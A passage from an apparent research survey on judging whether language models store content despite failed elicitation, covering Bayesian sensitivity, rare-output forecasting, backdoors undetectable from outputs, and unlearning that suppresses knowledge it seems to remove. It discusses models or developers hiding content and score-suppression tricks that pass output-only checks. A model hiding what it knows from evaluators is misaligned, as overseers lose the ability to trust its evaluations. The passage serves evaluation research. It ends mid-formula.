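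A model that can recognise the correct start of an answer may still fail to find it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question and choose the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the method improved results only about as much as ordinary beam search, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better, but the researchers had to supply the correct answers that the model never generated. Investigators can use either method to show that a model has information about an answer they already know, but not to reliably obtain an answer they don't know.

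## How much a failed elicitation shows

A single working prompt shows that a model can produce some content, but showing that it cannot requires knowing something about every prompt, including those nobody has tried. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes it as difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because some hard-to-find prompt might still elicit it. Showing that content is absent from the weights is harder still, since a model can store text that no feasible number of attempts would elicit.

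A failed elicitation can still be good evidence that the network doesn't store the content. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the procedure's sensitivity, which is the probability that it would have succeeded if the content had been there.

### From a failure to a probability

Suppose an investigator tests 200 models, 100 of which store a certain fact, with a procedure that never succeeds when the fact is absent. If the procedure's sensitivity is 90 per cent, it finds the fact in 90 models and fails on the other 110. Ten of those 110 store the fact, so a model on which the procedure fails still has about a 9 per cent chance of storing it. If the sensitivity is only 30 per cent, the procedure fails on 170 models, 70 of which store the fact, and that chance rises to about 41 per cent.

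Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let π be the probability of storage before the test, s the sensitivity, and f the false-positive rate, the probability of a success when the content is absent:

P(stored | failure) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With f at zero, a failure leaves these probabilities that the content is stored:

| Probability before the test | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 99% |
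|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% | 16% |

The bottom row might apply to a well-known fact that appears in thousands of training documents. Even if a test that finds stored content nine times out of ten fails, that should not persuade anyone that such a fact is missing. False positives make a failure even weaker evidence. If a prompt contains so many hints that it succeeds half the time without stored content, then with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and even prior odds, the probability that the content is stored despite a failure is 17 per cent. Without false positives, it would be 9 per cent.

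If a successful elicitation would have been evidence that a network stores something, a failed one is evidence that it doesn't. The probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a success and after a failure, so if a success would raise it, a failure must lower it. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. But a failure may lower the probability only slightly. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the example of gaps in the fossil record, which are very weak evidence against a species' existence because fossils form so rarely.

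Repeating a weak test helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. Ten independent failures at a sensitivity of 30 per cent would reduce the probability that the network stores the information from 50 per cent to just under 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰ / (1 + 0.7¹⁰)). If all ten fail because of the same instruction to refuse, the probability stays at 41 per cent, the same as after one failure.

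### No successes in 3,000 attempts

When attempts are independent samples, the earlier formula for repeated attempts also limits how often an output can occur. Setting the chance of no success in n samples, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent gives the largest rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, 3,000 samples without a success give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the success rate. At any higher rate, at least 95 per cent of such experiments would have produced one or more successes. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but it may also be close to the bound. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a billion queries would produce about a million successes. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion samples without a success.

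The bound also applies only to the source of the samples. Three thousand replies to one prompt bound the rate for that prompt. If the investigator draws 3,000 prompts at random from last month's conversations and samples one reply to each, the replies bound the average rate over conversations like those. That bound does not cover next month's users if they ask different questions, and it puts almost no limit on what someone could get by searching for a prompt that works.

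An average can also hide large differences between prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. An automatic judge rated Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B did no worse than Qwen2.5 7B on the first measure but worse on the second, so a small test can rank models in the wrong order.

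With so many samples, the judge's mistakes could matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the requests would appear to have received a harmful reply by chance. The low figure for Olmo makes such a high error rate unlikely. If the judge made mistakes equally often for every model and request, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000, which would explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

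Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful replies, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model:

estimated rate = average of P(reply | original) / P(reply | steered), with harmless replies counted as 0

If half of the steered model's replies are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples of the steered model, whereas 500 samples from the original would usually include no harmful replies. Because of the weighting, the result describes the original model even though the steered model wrote the replies. But the estimate can be too low if the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful reply that the steered model almost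 never gives.

### Forecasting outputs nobody has seen

Evaluators may also want to know what will happen over many more prompts than they can test. A prompt that has never produced a particular output may still have a measurable probability of producing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for a few hundred prompts and extrapolates from the ten highest values.

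Let Q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln Q(n) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach a probability of 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 will reach 1.7 per cent. An evaluator who had seen no successes could therefore still predict some at a larger scale.

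Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of eliciting the information with any one of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they give developers false reassurance.

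Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key term anywhere in them. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation sets and used prompts from the same source. The shared source is the more serious limitation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks.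 If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. No forecaster can predict the effect of those prompts if the common ones carry no information about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its highest scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. This may make a model safer to deploy, but the better forecast applies only to the fine-tuned model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead searches for the prompts with the most severe effects and estimates how likely they are under a reference distribution, so its estimates still depend on which prompts the investigator regards as normal.

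All these methods estimate how often an output will appear, not whether the weights store it. A model can store passages that will practically never appear, as with *The Da Vinci Code*. A model also assigns a tiny probability to almost any text, including text absent from its training data, so a forecast above zero is not evidence of storage.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted content

Investigators rarely know how sensitive their procedure is, but they can estimate its sensitivity by teaching a model some facts, running the procedure without using their knowledge of the training, and counting how many facts they recover. If they recover 18 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, but with so few facts the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. Across that range, at even prior odds, a later failure to elicit a fact would leave a probability of between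 1 and 24 per cent that the model stores it.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives an everyday example of this kind of check in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three showed a gain of at least four pounds. The same scales gave the right result when she picked up three one-pound copies of her book. She concludes that she had gained weight, because it would be a preposterous coincidence if scales that weighed the books correctly were all wrong about her weight.

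Her argument works because a scale weighs a book the same way it weighs a person. We have less reason to assume that an elicitation procedure works the same way on planted content as on content from ordinary training. Planted content may be easier to find because the model learned it recently, saw it many times in a few similar phrasings, or learned it in a format the investigator also uses for testing. It may be harder to find if it has few links to anything else the model knows, or if the model saw it in only one form, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies. Planting the content during the original training, as Apertus's developers did with their Gutenberg passages, removes some of these differences, but few investigators can do this with a large model.

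Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured the sensitivity of a test for leftover knowledge. They trained nine small open models on invented facts, five times each. Their test compares how well a model predicts these facts in new wordings with how well it predicts similar facts it has never seen, after adjusting for the original model's scores. It detected the planted facts in all 45 trained models and falsely detected them in one of the 45 control models trained without them.

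A record of 45 detections without a miss is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. However, detection may well succeed or fail together on all five training runs of the same model. If we count each set of five runs as one case, there are only nine cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 28 per cent.

Sensitivity also depends on how the content is hidden. Yang and Yeung left the knowledge in the trained models intact but lowered the output scores of the words in the answers. The test then missed the facts in 28 of 45 models, which reduced its sensitivity from 100 to 38 per cent. Investigators who report a sensitivity figure should therefore also describe what they planted and whether anything was suppressing it.

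### Tests that could not have failed

An earlier version of Yang and Yeung's test could not have detected anything. It ranked four planted facts against four unseen ones, and there are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank lowest, so even the strongest possible result had a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. Because the researchers were checking up to 20 altered models at once, they would reject none unless the strongest result among them had a probability below 1 in 400. The test rejected none of 820 models altered by various methods meant to remove the facts. With 16 unseen facts instead of four, it rejected 498.

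Mayo calls a case like the first version "bad evidence, no test". In her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found a flaw in the claim if there were one. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) calls this probability the severity with which the claim has passed. When the claim is that a model lacks some content, the flaw would be that the model has it, so severity is roughly what this discussion has called sensitivity.

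Mayo distinguishes between a probable claim and a well-tested one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a small model knows an obscure chemical method, and runs a test that would detect the method only 5 per cent of the time even if the model knew it. If the test finds nothing, the probability is still about 0.95 per cent. The investigator can reasonably believe that the model lacks the method, but almost all of that confidence comes from the prior estimate. Reporting this belief as a finding of the test would be misleading, even if the belief is true. Investigators who disagree about the prior can still agree on the test's sensitivity, so the sensitivity seems more useful to publish.

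### Masks and performance limits

Philosophers have met a similar problem in defining dispositions such as fragility or solubility. The simplest definition is that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. In 1994, C. B. Martin objected by imagining a device, the electro-fink, that is attached to a dead wire and makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire passes the test for being live, although it was dead until it was touched. In 1998, Alexander Bird described the opposite failure, using the example of a poison swallowed with an antidote. The poison is still poisonous, but the person survives.

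Both problems occur in elicitation. Fine-tuning that teaches a model the ability being tested resembles Martin's device, because the test creates what it is supposed to detect. An instruction to refuse or an output filter resembles an antidote and masks what the weights still store. The same problems affect Harding and Sharadin's proposal that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They need some way to exclude cases in which trying changes the model or something outside the model blocks the result.

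Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction, due to Noam Chomsky, between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the correct form. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people comparing humans with machines should make the same distinction, and gives two examples of how psychologists have used it.

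Babies drop toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but this might only mean that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed them objects that appeared to float, the babies looked longer, as if surprised. Measuring their gaze removed this limit on their performance, much as reading token probabilities can reveal text that a model never produces. Chimpanzees might likewise fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers it safer after this experiment to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim's failure to master grammar was more informative than chimpanzees' failure to speak because the researchers had removed a likely alternative explanation, though others might remain.

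### What no finite set of queries can settle

Suppose an investigator tries three million prompts and none elicits X. A second model could respond in exactly the same way to all three million and give X in response to one more. The results fit both models equally well. Trying that extra prompt would not solve the problem, because the same argument applies to the next one. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

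A similar argument applies to any generalisation from a finite number of observations. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might collapse under the next one of the same weight, but engineers know enough about steel to consider this unlikely. Investigators likewise need to know something about how models come to behave as they do. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that gives X in response to one arbitrary string and shows no trace of it elsewhere, but someone who wants to hide X can build one deliberately. The argument is therefore much more troubling when the developer, or the model itself, might have a reason to hide something.

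Yang and Yeung limit their version of the argument to tests that use only outputs and make no assumptions about which models are possible. Access to the weights, or reliable knowledge of how the developer trained the model, could rule out some of the alternatives. But access to the weights is not always enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever controls a classifier's training can plant behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect from its outputs or, for certain training methods, even from its weights and training data.

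Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common way of planting behaviour cannot give this kind of protection. If an attacker teaches a model a secret trigger rule only through labelled training examples, the training procedure is a method of learning the rule, so a defender with the same procedure and as many labelled examples could recover it. This helps less when an investigator's prompts have all failed, because the defender's examples must include inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. The proof also covers only working out the rule from such examples, not discovering that a rule exists.

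## Unlearning: knowledge removed or knowledge hidden

A failed elicitation is weaker evidence than usual that a model lacks some knowledge if someone has trained the model to fail. In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further to remove certain content, such as a person's private details or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. If the model then answers questions about that content badly, the weights may no longer store it, or the model may only have learned not to answer.

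### How the main methods work

The developer starts with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set of material that the model should still handle well. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction on the forget set, which often damages the rest of the model too. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. If "loss" is the model's average prediction error, the developer minimises:

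−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A larger α better protects the retained material. NPO, a common variant of gradient ascent, makes smaller updates on a text once it has become much less probable than it was in the original model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead. Training pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the input is about an unwanted topic, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. A third approach trains the model on wrong answers, for example on several sentences that each give a different wrong year for the same event.

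All these methods train for a change in the model's outputs or activations. Erasing a fact would produce that change, but so would a small adjustment that blocks the last step of recalling it. Either way, the model would then score near chance. Tests with prompts and probes can miss the difference. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) took RMU's resistance to such tests as a sign of robust removal, although Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the facts from RMU models by retraining them.

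### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger published their test in 2024, and later researchers have used it as a starting point. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups, using plain sentences.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, or 628 facts, as multiple-choice questions with the correct answers.
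4. Test it on the 157 facts in the fifth group.

The unlearning treated all five groups alike, so retraining that undoes the suppression of four may also undo it for the fifth. If the model can then answer the 157 questions in the fifth group, it cannot have learned the answers from the other 628, because the facts are independent. Had the model been fine-tuned on the same facts used in the test, one could object that it had just learned them again.

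To check the reasoning, Deeb and Roger gave random birth years to invented people and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. The model's best score on the last group was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing among four options.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and facts from its original training, including the dates of twentieth-century events and questions on hazardous knowledge. The researchers measured:

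recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent. Even when stronger RMU reduced that accuracy to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

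A model with none of the facts would still have a recovery rate above zero, because it could guess. If the original model scores 65 per cent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 38 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent then means a score of about 57 per cent, or four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still a large share for weights from which the facts had supposedly been removed.

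It is harder to be sure that real facts are independent. A model that has lost the date of a battle might narrow it down from what it knows about the rest of the war. A model can't work out the invented birthdays this way, but the results for them were mixed. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those lower rates are close to what guessing would produce.

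Another experiment with birthdays is more convincing, because Deeb and Roger made sure the facts survived. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning by changing only the second half, so the first half still held whatever it had learned. They also made hiding harder by requiring the model to forget some people's birthdays and keep others'. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays it was meant to forget and stayed at 82 per cent on the rest. Retraining on independent birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83 per cent, so the test can recover facts that it does not teach.

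The facts may still be in the network even if the test recovers nothing. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so undoing the suppression of 628 facts might not affect the other 157.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, give an example of a model recovering forgotten facts without being taught them again. They used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to recover those ten authors' full names by fine-tuning the model. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other questions about the same people, such as where a named author was born, did not restore the names, even though the questions contained them. Fine-tuning on questions that asked for the full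 names of different authors restored the forgotten names after a few updates, although those names did not appear in the new examples.

Gradient ascent had apparently suppressed a particular form of answer more than the facts themselves. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this kind of recovery much less likely. The rewording may help remove more of the information, or it may suppress answers to more phrasings of the question.

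### How quickly a model relearns

Many researchers use a simpler test. They fine-tune the model on the forget set and see how quickly its performance returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made the open model Yi-6B unlearn a set of research abstracts and computer code. With one version of gradient ascent, accuracy on this material fell from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77 per cent. They conclude that the unlearning had only suppressed the information.

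But a single pass over the answers might also have taught the model those answers. *BLADE* (2026) has the same difficulty. It describes a method whose almost perfect forgetting scores on TOFU got much worse when its developers fine-tuned the model once on the forget set. The better evidence in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* is that performance also improved after fine-tuning on retained or unrelated data, though more slowly.

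According to Deeb and Roger, the main weakness of relearning speed is the lack of a reliable baseline. Recovering a fact in ten steps means little unless we know how many steps a comparable model would need to learn it for the first time. The obvious baseline is a retrained reference, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, supplied this baseline for small image classifiers. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without the pictures from one of its ten classes, and used several unlearning methods to remove the same class from networks trained on it. They then fine-tuned the networks on five pictures from the missing class and counted the passes, or epochs, until accuracy on new pictures of that class reached 90 per cent.

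| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

The networks unlearned with SSD and POUR-D recovered the class much sooner than the retrained ones and remained better at everything else, which suggests that they still stored something useful about it. SCRUB looks worst on speed alone, but a network that had stored nothing about the missing class could also score 100 per cent on it, and zero on the others, by putting every picture in that class.

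Amnesiac seems to have damaged the network's ability to process pictures of the missing class, which would explain why it appeared to remove the class most thoroughly. Most of the networks retrained without the class could still learn it, so a network that cannot must differ from them in some way besides lacking knowledge of the class. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the retrained networks' internal representations of the class averaged 0.80 with one another, while those of the network unlearned with Amnesiac scored 0.09 against them. Deeb and Roger raise the related problem that, when a method is designed to slow fine-tuning, slow relearning does not show that the information has gone.

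For language models, the closest equivalent is a model trained on filtered data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models with 1.8 billion weights needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain unwanted knowledge after unlearning with RMU as they did when the relevant tokens had been left out of training from the start.

### Recovery from a model that was retrained

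Recovering knowledge after unlearning does not always show that some of it remained in the model. In *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a procedure that restored unlearned classes also worked on models retrained without those classes.

The researchers took an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They then applied 12 methods for removing one class, birds. One was retraining, which here meant fine-tuning the original ImageNet model on only the other nine classes. The retrained model never identified a bird correctly.

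To restore the class, Jang and colleagues gave each picture to both the original model and the altered one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find features characteristic of birds. At a middle layer, they changed the value of each such feature in the altered model to:

new value = altered model's value + 10 × (original model's value − altered model's value)

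If a feature had the value 1 in the original model and 0 in the altered one, the altered model would have 10. The remaining layers then processed the result as usual. The retrained model now classified between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent of the bird pictures correctly, depending on the layer.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to the earlier training on ImageNet-21K, whose effects remained after the retraining. That is plausible, and it means their retrained model is a proper reference only for a model that lacks CIFAR-10's pictures of birds, not for one that lacks any knowledge of birds. Developers of language models face the same ambiguity if they remove a fact from the fine-tuning data and start again from a base model that had already learned it.

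The procedure may also have supplied the information it seemed to recover. It copies features from a model that can recognise birds and has processed the same picture, and it amplifies them tenfold. The altered model then only needs to respond to a strong signal for "bird", without detecting the bird itself. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to run the procedure on a model trained from scratch without any birds. If that model also "recovered" the class, recovery would not be evidence that the other models had retained knowledge of it.

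One method, which resets some layers, stayed at zero after the same treatment. Jang and colleagues regard this as effective deletion. But the reset layers may have lost the ability to respond to the copied features while earlier layers still computed their own features.

### What counts as matching a retrained model

Most researchers accept a model retrained without the data to be forgotten as the standard for unlearning, although developers of large models can rarely afford to train one. Even with such a model, it is hard to say how closely an unlearned model must match it.

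Yang and Yeung examined this with the same small models and invented facts they had used to measure their test's sensitivity. In each of 45 cases, a model learned four facts to forget later and four to keep. A reference model went through the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. Yang and Yeung compared the reference models with 820 models they had altered using various unlearning methods.

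Researchers often judge such models by comparing their outputs with those of the reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung changed the wording and found that models rated adequate in this way still held the facts. In the new wordings, the models' average prediction error on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which means they gave the answers about 17 times the probability (e^2.82).

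The methods failed in different ways. Gradient ascent, NPO and another method that trains on particular sentences mostly suppressed those sentences, and 77 to 87 per cent of the resulting models failed a test with new wordings. Other methods changed the weights directly, for example by subtracting the change produced by learning the facts. Their effect extended better to new wordings, but they damaged facts the model was supposed to keep.

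Yang and Yeung also tried a stricter standard with fixed thresholds. A model had to pass the test with new wordings, have an error of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and, after relearning the forgotten facts, end up within 0.5 nats of the model before unlearning. Only 3 of the 820 altered models met all three conditions, but the retrained reference also met them in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the models that had not yet unlearned anything met the condition on retained facts in only 4 cases. The thresholds were too strict for models of this kind, so failing them was not evidence that a model still held the facts.

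A better standard would allow for variation between retrainings. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, predictions for individual facts commonly shifted by 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the model family. With tolerances based on this variation, 38 of the 820 altered models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. However, 29 of the 38 belonged to the Qwen family, which varied most and therefore had the easiest standard to meet. Only four passed when every family had to meet the smallest tolerance.

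Output-only checks also could not rule out deliberate suppression. In 45 models, the researchers had only lowered the output scores of the answer words, and 12 of these happened to end close enough to the reference's level to pass every such check. A relearning test would catch this trick, because the altered models recover at once, but a finite set of queries cannot exclude every trick of this kind.

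The experiments are small, with models of at most 1.7 billion weights and four facts to forget in each case. They are still a strong reason to run any test on the retrained reference before using that test on other models.

#### Knowing what the reference would know

A model can match a retrained reference and still predict some of the forget set. When Yang and Yeung applied their test to TOFU, it rejected all 16 altered models in each of three runs. The retrained model had never seen the forget-set answers, but its error on them was only 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 nats on new questions that no model had seen. It could infer much of their wording from the style of the remaining answers. Requiring an error of 8 nats on the forget set would therefore demand more forgetting than retraining produces.

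Without a reference, a developer may have no way to know the right level. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) explains that two different training sets can produce the same trained model, yet retraining after the same deletion may lead to very different results. Suppose one training set contains a fact only in the document to be deleted, and another also contains it in a document that stays. If both produce identical weights, a method that uses only the weights and the deleted document will treat them identically, even though it should remove the fact in the first case and leave it in the second.

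The order of training matters too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. For a simple linear model, they prove that gradient ascent drives apart two models trained on the same data in different orders. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least:

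C × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and the models. If ρ is 0.05, this lower bound grows by a factor of about 17,000 over 100 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the same retrained reference.

Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them unlearn one dataset. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by more than 20 per cent between orders. This dependence on order does not affect methods that also use retained data, but it makes a good result for one model weak evidence about another with a different training history.

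### Facts added by fine-tuning

Invented facts make good controls because researchers know exactly when a model learned them and can train a reference model without them. But the model has to learn them through extra training, which seems to make them easier to remove. Deeb and Roger noticed this difference when they tested two unlearning methods. Retraining recovered few of the invented birthdays, though the same methods had left pretrained facts largely recoverable.

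Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a more direct comparison. In two models that accept both pictures and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared unlearning of real faces and landmarks from the original training with unlearning of invented ones added by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the invented people and places collapsed during the first pass over the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

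Fine-tuned facts may be more isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge. They can also be removed simply by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning, which loses no other knowledge from the original training. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always loses some other knowledge, and that for large amounts of forgetting the minimum loss grows roughly with the square of the amount forgotten.

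The time since a model learned something does not fully explain how unlearning affects it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with four stages of fine-tuning, the models usually unlearned the most recent stage most slowly. However, the forget set consisted of polite refusals, so the experiments tested the unlearning of a habit rather than facts.

Six of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed for models of this kind use knowledge added by fine-tuning. Success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method would remove pretrained facts. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot remove isolated, recently added facts will probably do no better with pretrained ones. Yang and Yeung's negative results are therefore more worrying, since their models had also learned the facts in extra training.

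The new benchmark also tests whether forgetting extends beyond the examples used for unlearning. After RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on one type of question about the forgotten concepts fell from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent when the question included a picture, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent when it was in text alone. The model had clearly retained its knowledge of these people and places, though it may have lost some of its ability to recognise them.

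### Distillation into a fresh network

If unlearning leaves information in the old weights, one solution is to discard them and train a new network to imitate the old network's outputs, a process called distillation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the new network also learns the unwanted knowledge.

Researchers trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. A second model of the same design had seen only the English text. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

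All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The fresh network learned at about the same rate as the model that had never seen Korean. It is an important control because it had the same training target as the formerly bilingual model and differed only in its starting weights. The same pattern appeared when the knowledge to be removed was multiplication and division. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a model can match a reference's outputs and still store what the reference lacks.

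In practice, a developer has no English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore first applied ordinary unlearning and used the resulting model as the teacher. The fresh networks again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the unlearning. RMU left the arithmetic model with 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 per cent for another method, and the fresh network trained to imitate the RMU model was less resistant.

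Distillation transfers whatever information the teacher's outputs contain, which could include information that a low score conceals. For example, if the teacher always avoids the correct year, the new network could learn from the teacher's answers which year to avoid. A teacher that gives every year the same probability would not pass on this information.

Training a fresh network is expensive. Lee and colleagues also describe a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation:

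damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the old weights unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 removes them entirely. Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more computation. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the model with the strongest setting was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computation used for retraining.

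The evidence for larger models is weaker. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small amount of text they used for the repair, equal to 0.015 per cent of the original training data.

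### Unlearning in less common directions

Two methods from 2026 keep the old weights but change them differently. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number. Its developers removed a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned the model on a random tenth of what it had forgotten. They measured how easily the forgotten answers could be completed from a short beginning, and did the same with a reference model trained only on the retained data. With NPO, the new method stayed close to the reference throughout. This comparison is much better evidence than relearning speed alone, but it can only reveal differences that the chosen fine-tuning brings out.

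Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the way activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation across the forget set, and many facts share them. Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods mainly change activations along these dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of the change. In a simplified model, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse along a direction is about:

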